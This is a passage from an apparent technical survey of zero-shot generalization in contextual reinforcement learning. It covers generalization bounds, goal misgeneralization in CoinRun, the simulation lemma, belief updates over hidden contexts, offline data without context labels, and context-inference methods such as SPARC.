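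The general problem is harder when policies have memory. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when to pause and resume a prostate cancer drug, with the patient as a hidden context. Its first bound covers any policy that depends on the patient's history, and requires more patients as the number of possible histories grows. Even if a clinic recorded the blood marker only as high or low, 65 monthly visits with two treatment options would allow more than $10^{38}$ histories. The second bound avoids this by assuming that similar patients give similar returns under every policy. However, with four numbers describing each patient, the error shrinks only as about $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes roughly 16 times as many patients, compared with four times as many for the Hoeffding error, which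 shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$.

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) considers agents that must generalize from a single training context. With $n = 1$, the Hoeffding error exceeds 1 even for one fixed policy, so any guarantee must come from assumptions about how physical parameters such as mass and friction affect the dynamics.

### Problems with the gap as a measure

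A policy can have a small gap and still perform poorly. In the table above, choosing drugs at random has the same gap as "always S" but a lower return. A method can also reduce the gap by doing worse in training, without improving on the test contexts.

A large gap doesn't necessarily mean overfitting, because the test contexts may be harder. In Majumdar and colleagues' experiment with shifted obstacles, the ordinary policy trained on 5,000 environments collided in 5.4% of new environments with mostly small obstacles. A policy trained on the same distribution, but using the bound for shifted tests, collided in 8.2% of environments with larger obstacles. A policy trained on the larger obstacles still collided in 7.9% of those environments, so most of the difference arose because they were harder. This comparison seems more informative than the gap alone, but it requires training on the test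 distribution, which may not be possible. The gap is also hard to interpret if training and test contexts use different reward scales.

Kirk and colleagues still recommend reporting the generalization gap alongside test return, though not in place of it, to break ties or to inform users who need predictable performance. Benchmarks often differ greatly from the tasks people eventually care about, so a high test return on a benchmark may not carry over. Someone deploying an agent somewhere new might prefer the algorithm with the smaller gap, in the hope that its performance will change less. Reporting both seems right, because the gap helps explain a low test return. In that case, a small gap suggests that the agent hasn't learned the training contexts well, while a large one suggests overfitting or harder test contexts.

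### Choosing which contexts to train on

So far the agent has had no control over which training contexts it gets. In Kirk and colleagues' controllable version of the problem, the learning algorithm may change how often each context in $C_{\text{train}}$ occurs during training, but it may not use contexts outside that set.

*Self-Paced Context Evaluation for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Eimer, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2021) uses this freedom to build a curriculum. Its algorithm, SPACE, starts with one random context. After each update, it picks the contexts where the agent's estimate of its own return has risen most, on the theory that the agent has more to learn there. When the estimates stabilize, it adds more contexts. In a small demonstration, an agent had to balance poles of three lengths on a moving cart. It reached an average return of about 25 when training cycled through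 the lengths one episode at a time, and about 150 with SPACE.

SPACE changes only the training schedule, and the objective is still the plain average over all the contexts. A better schedule can help the agent find a better policy, but it doesn't add independent contexts, so $n$ in the Hoeffding bound stays the same.

### The average is a choice

Averaging over contexts lets good results in some make up for bad results in others. In the three-drug example with one-step episodes, L has the highest average return when context 1 has probability 0.8, but it does nothing for one patient in five. Maximizing the return in the worst context would mean choosing S, which lowers the average by a quarter. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* notes the related problem that agents trained across many environments are often suboptimal in individual ones.

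Xie and colleagues call the average over patients the natural goal when a policy must treat a new patient without practising on them first. They also consider a worst-case objective, because their tumour growth model relies on sparse records from only 32 patients and could be wrong. For this objective, they train the policy against an adversary that can change the patient's dynamics within set limits. In their simulations, this policy did nearly as well as the ordinary one when the model was correct and much better when the dynamics shifted. The loss in performance from using a worst-case objective can be much larger, as in the three-drug example.

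Worst cases are also harder to estimate from a sample. If a policy fails badly in 1% of contexts, a random sample of 200 contexts will include none of them about 13% of the time. If it fails in 0.1% of contexts, the sample will include none of them about 82% of the time. These failures barely affect the average, so the Hoeffding bound still holds, but the worst return in the sample may be far above the true worst case. Researchers who want a worst-case guarantee therefore have to specify which contexts it covers, as Xie and colleagues do when they set limits on the adversary.

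## What must be assumed for a policy to work in new contexts

Hallak and colleagues' definition lets $M$ assign any MDP to any context, as long as all the MDPs share the same states and actions. A high return on the training contexts therefore implies nothing about the return in a new context. Suppose there are two actions, and in some new context one earns 1 per step and the other earns 0. A second contextual MDP could match the first on every training context but swap these two rewards in the new one. Training would produce the same policy in both. If that policy doesn't see rewards at test time, it also acts the same way in both versions of the new context, so its returns in the two versions add up to $H$. It therefore earns at most $H/2$ in one of them, where the best policy earns $H$.

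The Hoeffding bound is consistent with this because it covers average performance over the distribution that produced the training contexts, and one new context may contribute little to that average. A guarantee for particular new contexts, or for another distribution, needs an assumption about what the contexts have in common.

### Two goals that fit the same training levels

The platform game CoinRun is a practical example of this failure. In the original version by Cobbe and colleagues, the agent starts at the far left of every level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right. "Move right" and "get the coin" therefore describe the task equally well, and testing on held-out levels can't distinguish them because the coin is at the far right there too.

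Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it were maximizing a different reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

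Success rates alone can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the randomized levels. But the route to the end of a level often passes through the coin, and a baseline agent, included to measure how often this happens, collected it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper's remedy isn't zero-shot transfer, because the agent continues learning on the randomized levels, though without rewards.

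The agents may have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end, since both behaviors fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future return, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. So the policy and the critic relied on different features, neither of which was the coin.

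More levels of the same kind would not help, because every one of them fits both goals. But when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reproduced the failure, and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere in the level. Varying the object's position works less well in some games. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where the agent had to reach cheese in the upper right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

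Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which behaviour is right in a new context. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The designer may have wanted them to choose lines, but nothing in training favoured shape over colour.

### Similar transitions and rewards

Perhaps a policy will transfer if the context-MDPs are similar enough. Scale rewards so that the return of an episode lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that, for every state and action, the rewards in two contexts differ by at most $\xi_r$ and the transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Now run one policy in both contexts:

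1. As long as the two runs are in the same state and take the same action, we can couple their randomness so that they reach the same next state with probability at least $1 - \xi_{tr}$.
2. The chance that they separate at some point in $H$ steps is then at most $H\xi_{tr}$. If they do, their returns differ by at most 1.
3. If they never separate, their returns differ by at most $H\xi_r$.

The policy's expected returns $V_1(\pi)$ and $V_2(\pi)$ therefore satisfy

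$$|V_1(\pi) - V_2(\pi)| \leq H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr}).$$

This is the classical simulation lemma. When the best policy for one context is used in the other, its return falls short of the best possible there by at most twice this bound. With 100 steps and differences of 0.0005 in both rewards and transitions, the bound is 0.1, so the shortfall is at most 0.2. With differences of 0.01, the bound is 2, which is useless for returns between 0 and 1. The bound is useful only when the differences are well below $1/H$.

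*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) proves that generalization can be intractable even when the differences between contexts are of order $1/H$ and a single policy is nearly optimal from the starting state in every context. The paper calls the combination of these two conditions weak proximity.

The counterexample is a tree in which the agent chooses left or right at each of $H$ levels. The tree is the same in every context and only the rewards differ. Halfway down, it has split into $2^{H/2-1}$ branches. One path to the bottom has a total reward of 1 in every context. Each of the other branches also contains one path with a total reward of 1. This path is at the same relative position in each of those branches, but the position changes with the context. The rewards come in amounts of order $1/H$ along the lower part of each path, which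 keeps the contexts similar.

The agent can easily solve any single context by picking a branch, searching its first few levels for a reward and following the rewards down. But the path it finds almost always fails in other contexts. Only the shared path works in all of them, and the branches without it look alike. With $H = 100$ there are about 560 trillion branches to search. Malik and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed to get within 1/4 of the best average return grows exponentially with the smaller of the horizon and the number of features that describe a state and action. This holds for any algorithm, even one that can sample contexts for free and query any state directly. A similar construction works when the contexts have identical rewards and differ only in their transitions.

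Unlike in CoinRun, training returns here easily identify the right policy once the agent has tried it, because a path with a return of 1 in two different contexts must be the shared one. The difficulty is finding that path in a reasonable time. Even if the agent can practise in the test context, it can solve that context substantially faster than an untrained agent only if it has already made exponentially many queries during training. Pre-training on similar contexts can therefore be worthless in the worst case.

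The positive result needs strong proximity, which requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state in every context. The tree violates this because, in a wrong branch, the best way to continue depends on the context. Malik and colleagues also assume that all contexts share the same deterministic transitions, so a given sequence of actions always leads to the same state. Their algorithm builds up such a sequence one step at a time:

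1. Sample $n$ contexts. In each, replay the actions chosen so far and try every possible next action.
2. Estimate the best return still achievable after each action, using a procedure that the algorithm takes as given.
3. Average the estimates over the contexts and add the best action to the sequence.

With $n = (H^2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2H|A|/\delta)$, the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon + 3\alpha H + 3\beta H$ of the best average return with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the most that the shared policy falls short in any context and $\beta$ is the error of the estimates. For 10 steps, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $n$ is about 67,000 sampled contexts at each step. That is a lot for such a small problem, but $n$ doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps. The rewards may differ between contexts by any amount, provided the shared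 policy remains good.

Machines of the same model with small manufacturing differences might satisfy the simulation lemma's conditions if episodes are short. Strong proximity could hold for a vehicle on a fixed road network when the context is the price of fuel. The price changes every reward, but the route that uses the least fuel is still best from every junction. The three-drug example fails because the best policy that ignores the context, "always S", falls short by 40% in both contexts.

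If the state includes the context, the policy "L in context 1, R in context 2" is optimal everywhere, but different contexts then have no states in common, and the similarity conditions no longer connect them. Malik and colleagues give the example of driving in countries with different traffic signs. Their positive result might apply if a known function extracted the meaning of each sign, but such a function is rarely available in advance. They consider the result preliminary and far from the practice of reinforcement learning.

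### Smooth dependence on the context

In many physical problems, we know that nearby contexts are similar, and we also know the equations, so we can calculate how a small change in the context would affect the next state. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* uses this calculation to train an agent for a range of contexts while collecting data in only one, $c_0$. The agent sees the context.

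Let $f^c(s,a)$ be the next state in context $c$, assuming deterministic transitions. The Q-function $Q^c(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^c(s,a) = R^c(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^c(s',a')\big], \qquad s' = f^c(s,a).$$

The agent can't evaluate this for $c \neq c_0$, because it has no data from $c$. Write $\Delta = c - c_0$ and expand the next state to first order:

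$$\tilde{s}' = f^{c_0}(s,a) + \partial_c f^{c_0}(s,a)\,\Delta.$$

The reward changes for two reasons. It may depend on the context directly, and it also depends on the next state, which has moved. The chain rule gives

$$\tilde{r} = R^{c_0} + \partial_c R^{c_0}\,\Delta + \partial_{s'} R^{c_0}\,\partial_c f^{c_0}\,\Delta.$$

Replacing the reward and next state with these estimates gives the context-enhanced Bellman equation,

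$$Q_{CE}^c(s,a) = \tilde{r} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_{CE}^c(\tilde{s}',a')\big].$$

A first-order expansion leaves an error proportional to $\|\Delta\|^2$ at each step. The paper proves that the error in the whole Q-function is also at most a constant times $\|\Delta\|^2$, and that a policy nearly optimal for the approximate equation is nearly optimal for the true one.

For example, suppose a standard push increases a box's speed by $1/m$, where $m$ is its mass, and all the training data come from a 1 kg box. The linear estimate of the increase is $1 - (m-1)$.

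| Mass | True increase in speed | Linear estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 kg | 0.909 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1.2 kg | 0.833 | 0.8 | 0.033 |
| 2 kg | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Doubling the distance from 0.1 to 0.2 kg nearly quadruples the error. At 2 kg, the box's estimated movement is zero.

The proof also requires a small discount factor. A small error in the state affects the next state both directly and through the policy's choice of action, so it can grow at every step, and discounting has to shrink it faster than it grows. For contexts close to $c_0$, the condition is roughly $\gamma < 1/(D(1+L))$, where $D$ measures how sensitive the next state is to its inputs and $L$ measures how quickly the policy's actions change with the state. If both equal 1, $\gamma$ must be below 0.5, which gives an effective horizon of at most two steps. Unless the policy reacts very weakly to the state, the theorem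 therefore covers much shorter horizons than most control problems need, and whether the method works over longer ones has to be tested experimentally.

For each recorded transition, the method picks a nearby context at random and adds the corrections above to produce an artificial transition for that context. The experiments compared this with ordinary training in $c_0$ and with local domain randomization, which collects real data from nearby contexts in the simulator. On a small grid where the context was the probability of slipping, the error grew with the square of the distance, as the theory predicts. In a pendulum task with varying gravity and target torque, both the artificial data and domain randomization consistently did better than ordinary training, and the artificial data did much better than domain randomization at torques above 0.6.

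The results were less uniform for simulated animals. A cheetah had to run at a speed set by the context. At target speeds between 0 and 2, both methods did almost as well as in the training context, while performance with ordinary training started to decline. Above 2.6, ordinary training did best. For an ant that had to run in a given direction, the artificial data matched domain randomization in most contexts but did worse in part of the range. The context changed only the reward in these two tasks, so they don't test the correction to the dynamics.

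Smoothness is plausible for the length of a pendulum or the mass of a drone, provided that someone has the equations or a simulator that can compute derivatives. It is less plausible when objects touch. For example, static friction keeps a heavy enough box from moving at all when pushed, and the mass at which this happens can't be predicted from the derivative at 1 kg.

### Coverage of states within the training contexts

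Game levels generated from seeds have no useful derivative with respect to the context, but an agent can still learn more from its training levels. An agent that has learned to solve its training contexts mostly sees states along the best routes, and this narrow set can contain accidental patterns.

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one of the four arms and has to reach the centre. In training, each starting arm has its own background colour, so along the best routes the colour determines the correct action. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from the current policy's episodes, solved all four contexts but didn't reliably generalize to a new background colour. The agent can also move directly between neighbouring arms, so if it wanders before heading for the centre, it sees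 every training colour with every correct action, and colour stops being a useful cue. Agents trained this way did much better on the new colour, even though they couldn't encounter it in training.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a context reachable if the agent could encounter its starting state during training. In a maze task, this includes new starting positions in the training mazes but not mazes with different walls. More exploration helps with reachable contexts because the agent can practise in them. For unreachable contexts, they argue that exploration works like data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples), because the agent learns from the extra states which differences don't matter.

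Exploration can also introduce new accidental patterns by causing the agent to learn from wrong values. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action partly from their own estimate for the next state, and that estimate can be wrong when exploration takes the agent to states where it hasn't tried the policy's preferred actions. Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random transitions to the training data in Four Rooms, a grid of rooms with varying doorways, goals and starting positions. The test return rose slightly, but so did the average error in the estimated values.

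Explore-Go is designed to get the extra states without the errors. Each training episode begins with a random number of exploration steps, during which the agent ignores the reward. The agent then treats the state it has reached as the start of an ordinary episode and learns only from what follows, so it practises solving the task from many more states. There is no exploration phase at test time.

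In Four Rooms, with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, Explore-Go improved test returns for both PPO and DQN, an algorithm that learns values from stored transitions. The comparison counts the exploration steps, so Explore-Go learned from less data than the baselines. A method that explored throughout training covered more of the states and actions but had larger value errors and generalized less well. This fits the explanation, although the authors acknowledge that their experiments don't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Explore-Go also improved test returns in a ViZDoom maze, where the agent has only a first-person view.

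The 2024 paper trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and found no clear difference from PPO in 11, possible gains in three and possible losses in two. It tentatively attributes these results to its exploration method not reaching interesting new states. That is plausible, since in the three games with possible gains, the scene changes even if the player hardly moves.

Exploration can stop an agent from relying on a pattern only if that pattern fails somewhere in the training contexts. It wouldn't have helped the original CoinRun agents, because the coin was always at the right-hand end, wherever the agent went. Exploration seems best suited to problems like warehouse navigation, where a robot can roam safely and still complete the task from wherever it ends up. It is poorly suited to medical treatment, because a clinic can't put patients into unnecessary states for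 the sake of exploration.

### Choosing which contexts to train on

A designer who can train in any context must decide which ones to use. Training a separate policy for every context takes a lot of training, and a single policy trained on all of them can become worse at some. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains policies on a few source contexts and uses them in the rest without further training. It chooses the sources one at a time, each time picking the context that is estimated to most improve average return over all the contexts. This produces several policies, whereas the SPACE curriculum reorders the contexts for a single policy.

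Suppose box masses are spread evenly between 1 and 5 kg, and a policy trained at mass $x$ earns $1 - 0.2|x - x'|$ at mass $x'$. The best single training mass is 3 kg, with an average return of 0.8. If we add a second policy and use the better of the two for each box, the best second training mass is about 4.3 kg (or, by symmetry, 1.7 kg), which raises the average to about 0.87. Choosing both masses together would give 2 and 4 kg and an average of 0.9, so choosing them one at a time lowers the average return by only about 0.03 here.

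The calculation depends on knowing how returns fall with distance. Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this pattern varies between problems and that different patterns call for different ways of choosing sources. In what they call a Mountain structure, the further the source context is from the target, the further a policy's return falls below what training in the target would achieve, much as in the box example. Their method tries to detect the structure during training and switches between two selection rules. One uses clustering, and the other uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untried points from values at nearby ones.

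The method that adapts its selection rule to the problem did 12.49% better on an aggregated metric than the strongest earlier method, across synthetic data and benchmarks in continuous control, traffic control and agricultural management. This suggests that the adaptation is worthwhile, but an aggregate can hide large differences between benchmarks, and a 12.49% improvement on this metric doesn't necessarily mean 12.49% more return on any of them.

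This approach suits problems like traffic control, where engineers can simulate different traffic conditions and measure the actual ones before choosing a policy. It is harder to apply to patients, because a clinic can't create a patient with a chosen physiology or tell in advance which policy suits a new patient. The selection procedure uses returns that earlier policies achieved in the target contexts, so the target contexts serve as validation contexts rather than test contexts.

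## What changes when the agent cannot see the context

The best achievable return depends on what the agent knows about its context, and when. There are four cases:

1. The agent sees the context in both training and testing, like a delivery robot that weighs its load before setting off.
2. The agent sees the context only in training. For example, a simulator stores the friction of its floor, so a designer can pass that number to the agent, but the real robot may have no way to measure it.
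3. The agent never sees the context but can infer it from the history of the episode, as a doctor can from a patient's response to the first dose.
4. The agent never sees the context and can't infer it in time to use it. This happens when an episode has only one step, or when contexts differ only in their rewards and the agent doesn't observe rewards.

Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that takes the context as a direct input may not be useful for robots trained in simulation, because that input is missing at test time. Seeing the context in training may make a good policy easier to find, but it can't raise the best return a policy can achieve without the context. Ghosh and colleagues argue that having few training contexts makes even a fully observed task partially observable, because an agent that sees a new context may still not know how the environment behaves in it.

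### The two-context example over 10 steps

In the three-drug example, L gives a reward of 1 per step in context 1 and 0 in context 2, R does the reverse, and S gives 0.6 per step in both. The two contexts are equally likely, and an episode now lasts 10 steps.

An agent that sees the context picks the right drug every time and earns 10.

Suppose the agent sees neither the context nor its own history. It then has the same information at every step, so it can only pick L, R and S with fixed probabilities $l$, $r$ and $s$. Its average reward per step is $0.5l + 0.5r + 0.6s$, so the best memoryless policy always picks S and has an expected return of 6.

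An agent with memory can try L once. If the reward is 1, the agent is in context 1 and keeps choosing L, for a total of 10. If the reward is 0, it switches to R and earns 9 over the remaining steps. The average is 9.5. Choosing S first doesn't help, because S has the same reward in both contexts, so the agent can't learn from it which context it is in. An agent that chooses S for $k$ steps before trying L earns $9.5 - 0.4k$ on average.

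Over $H$ steps, trying L and then committing earns $H - 0.5$ on average, while always choosing S earns $0.6H$.

| Horizon | Context seen | Try L once, then commit | Always S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 60 |

In a one-step episode, S is best because the agent has no later step in which to use what it learns. The trial is worthwhile in episodes of two or more steps. In those episodes, an agent with memory loses 0.5 per episode when the context is hidden, regardless of length, while the loss without memory is $0.4H$ and grows with the length of the episode.

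### Updating a belief about the context

The agent in the example became certain after one trial. In general, the evidence is weaker and the agent has to keep a belief $b_t(c)$, the probability of each context given the history so far. The starting state may already be informative, so the initial belief is proportional to $p(c)\,p(s_0 \mid c)$. After each step, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(c) = \frac{b_t(c)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c)\; P(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, c)}{\sum_{c'} b_t(c')\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c')\; P(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, c')}.$$

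The numerator multiplies the old belief by the probability of what the agent just observed if the context were $c$. The denominator makes the beliefs sum to 1. If the agent tries L and receives a reward of 1, its belief in context 1 becomes $(0.5 \times 1)/(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 1$. If it tries S, the observed reward is equally likely in both contexts, so the belief stays at 0.5.

Now suppose the drugs are less reliable. L cures with probability 0.8 in context 1 and 0.2 in context 2, and R does the reverse. A cure earns 1, and S still earns 0.6. One cure with L raises the belief in context 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. If the second attempt fails, the belief returns to 0.5. On the last step, L is better than S only if the belief in context 1 exceeds 2/3.

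Weaker evidence makes experimenting less attractive. With two steps, trying L first earns 1.18 on average, slightly less than the 1.2 from choosing S twice. With three steps, the best policy that starts with L earns about 1.89, more than the 1.8 from choosing S every time. So experimenting is now worthwhile only when there are at least three steps, rather than two.

The update requires the transition and reward probabilities for every context, and learning these from episodes with hidden contexts is a much harder problem. The update also assumes that the context stays fixed. If the context could change, old evidence would become less reliable. For continuous contexts such as masses, an integral replaces the sum.

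### Domain randomization with and without memory

Domain randomization maximizes the average return over contexts, usually without showing them to the agent. In the drug example, a memoryless policy receives the same input in both contexts and must respond the same way, so training pushes it towards the compromise, S. A recurrent neural network keeps an internal state between steps, so its actions can depend on the history. Training it on the same average return can teach it to try L once and then commit to a choice based on the result, without anyone programming the belief update.

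Sometimes no single action works acceptably in every context. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two contexts and two actions, where each action earns 1 in one context and 0 in the other. It concludes that an agent without the context cannot work out which action is best. This holds for a memoryless agent, which averages 0.5 per step across the two contexts whatever it does. But in a longer episode, an agent that sees and remembers its rewards would know the right action after one try.

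*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* separates these situations in its benchmark. It calls contexts overlapping if a single policy can do well in all of them without seeing the context or using memory, as when only mass and friction vary. In most of its non-overlapping tasks, the context either reverses the effect of every motor command or swaps two control channels. The scores below are scaled by the range of returns in each task and averaged over training and test contexts.

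| Agent | Overlapping contexts | Non-overlapping contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago, a recurrent agent without the context | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Agent with the true context as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.74 |

With overlapping contexts, the memoryless agent did about as well as the agent that saw the context. With non-overlapping contexts, the memoryless agent did much worse, while the recurrent agent, Amago, almost matched the agent that saw the context. This pattern is what we would expect from the drug example, but Amago also has many more parameters and uses a different learning algorithm, so memory may not account for the whole difference.

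### Recorded data without context labels

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded episodes, without letting it try actions itself. Suppose the records come from doctors who could tell the two types of patient apart and always gave the right drug. If nobody recorded the type, the data show L curing everyone who took it. A program that assumes L would work as well for all patients estimates its reward at 1 per step, but L would cure only half of them.

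Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. If the data have no context labels, the transitions at each step $h$ are consistent with a single averaged MDP, whose transition probabilities are

$$\bar{P}_h(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mu_{c,h}(s,a)\, P_{c,h}(s' \mid s, a)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mu_{c,h}(s,a)\big]}.$$

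Here $\mu_{c,h}(s,a)$ is how often the data from context $c$ contain action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Rewards are averaged the same way. The weights depend on the behavior that generated the data, so the averaged MDP can differ greatly from a plain average over contexts.

The example has one step, three actions and two equally likely contexts, $v$ and $w$. The data come from people who acted almost perfectly in each context, with a small probability $\epsilon$ of choosing the second action in $v$.

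| Action | Reward in $v$ | Reward in $w$ | Share of data in $v$ | Share of data in $w$ | Reward in pooled data | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | $1-\epsilon$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the pooled data, actions 1 and 3 look perfect and action 2 looks useless. A program that learns from these data therefore chooses action 1 or 3 and earns 0 on average, while action 2 would earn 0.5. More data of the same kind would not change its choice.

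The result covers policies that depend only on the current state and step, and it treats each step of the data separately. Whole episodes can contain more information. If the doctors in the drug example had chosen drugs at random, L would have worked half the time overall, but within one episode it would have worked either always or never. No MDP with a single state could produce that pattern, so a method that keeps episodes intact and learns a policy with memory could use it.

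Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the data from each context separate. Their two algorithms evaluate a policy on each dataset, assigning low values to actions with little data, and search for one policy that does well across them. One part of the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of contexts $n$, and another depends on how well the data cover the actions of a good policy. The labels only need to show which episodes came from the same context, not describe the context itself.

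### Whether showing the context helps

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proved that a policy that is optimal in every context is only guaranteed to exist if it takes the context as an input. This is because two contexts may have a conflict state, which is a state reachable in both where the best actions differ. The drug example's single state is one. If there are no conflict states, one policy can be optimal in every context without seeing which context it is in. The proof doesn't consider policies with memory, but in the drug example even the best of these falls 0.5 short.

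To study the effect of hidden context experimentally, researchers built CARL, a library of standard reinforcement learning environments with 145 adjustable context features, such as gravity and pole length. In one experiment, they trained a memoryless agent on CartPole with 64 different pole lengths, without showing it the length, and compared it with 64 specialized agents, one for each length. The general agent's return was at least 30 points lower on average, and it completed about 40% fewer episodes. Part of this gap may come from the difficulty of training on many contexts at once, which would remain even if the agent saw the length.

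They then tested the simplest way of showing the context, adding its value to the observation. In Walker, where a simulated two-legged robot had to walk in air of varying viscosity, the agents that saw the context learned faster and reached a higher return. An agent that received only the viscosity did better on test contexts than one that also received all the features that never varied. In Pendulum, showing the length did not meaningfully change the average return. On unseen lengths, the agent with the context sometimes did better than the agent without it and sometimes did far worse.

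In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) extended this comparison to agents that infer the context. They used four CARL tasks and trained each agent 10 times. The table gives the area under the training curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster or reaches higher returns.

| Task and context | Hidden | Shown | Inferred, encoder trained separately | Inferred, encoder trained with the policy |
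|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time between steps | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum, length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −108,771 | −78,892 |
| MountainCar, engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Ant, torso mass | 57,552 | −20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

The context matters most in MountainCar, where some engine powers are negative, so the same action can drive the car in opposite directions depending on the context. Every position on the hill is therefore likely to be a conflict state, and the agent that could not see the context learned almost nothing. In CartPole, the context made hardly any difference.

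In Ant, surprisingly, the agent that saw the true mass did worst. Ndir and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that the mass values, 25 to 75, were much larger than the other inputs, which can disrupt a neural network's training. The paper lists only 30,000 training steps, or about 30 full-length Ant episodes, so the ranking might change with longer training.

### Learning to infer the context

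Methods that infer a context usually train a network, called the encoder, to compress recent transitions into a few numbers, the context encoding, which the policy takes as input. Ndir and colleagues compared training the encoder separately to predict the next state with training it together with the policy, so that it learns to keep whatever helps the policy choose actions. An encoder trained with the policy may, for example, leave out the exact strength of gravity if a robot can use the same gait over a wide range of values.

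Scores on test contexts are scaled so that 0 is a random agent and 1 is an agent trained only in the default context. Joint training did better in three of the four tasks. Its largest gain was in Pendulum, where it scored 0.38 against −0.10. For pendulum lengths outside the training range, however, it scored −0.03, no better than random. In MountainCar, joint training scored much worse, 0.09 against 0.59, although it had done better during training.

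The encoder receives different data in training and testing, which may contribute to such failures. In training, it receives transitions sampled from everything the agent has stored for the current context, including earlier episodes. At test time, it receives only transitions from the current episode, and at the first step there are none. Training also requires knowing which stored transitions share a context, and Wang and colleagues' pooled data lacks that information.

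Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, used the true context in training only. Their method, SPARC, trains two policies at the same time:

1. The expert policy sees the context $c$. An encoder turns it into a short list of numbers, $z = \psi(c)$, and reinforcement learning trains the expert to act on $z$ and the current observation.
2. The adapter policy sees the last 50 observations and actions, $h$, instead of the context. It computes an estimate $\hat{z} = \phi(h)$ and learns by minimizing the squared error $(z - \hat{z})^2$. It copies its other layers from the expert.

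The adapter acts during training, so it experiences the situations its own mistakes lead to. At test time, only the adapter is needed. An earlier method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains the expert first and the adapter afterwards, so researchers must choose one version of the expert for the adapter to copy.

Minimizing squared error makes $\hat{z}$ approximate the average of $z$ over the contexts that fit the history. If the expert encodes the two contexts of the drug example as 0 and 1, the adapter starts at 0.5. The expert never had to act on 0.5, so its training didn't teach it to choose S there. The expert also has no reason to gather information. In the tiger problem, it knows where the tiger is, so it never listens, and an adapter that relies on the expert's layers may not learn to listen either. This probably matters little in racing, where driving a car reveals how it handles.

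These encoders also leave out rewards. SPARC uses observations and actions. Ndir and colleagues use states, actions and next states, as does *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks*. None of them could identify the context in the drug example unless the treatment's outcome were part of the state. Ndir and colleagues suggest adding rewards in future work.

### How an agent with the true context can do worse

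The best policy that sees the context is at least as good as the best policy that doesn't, because it can ignore the extra input. When an agent given the true context does worse than one without it, the cause must be what the agent learned or other inputs it lacks.

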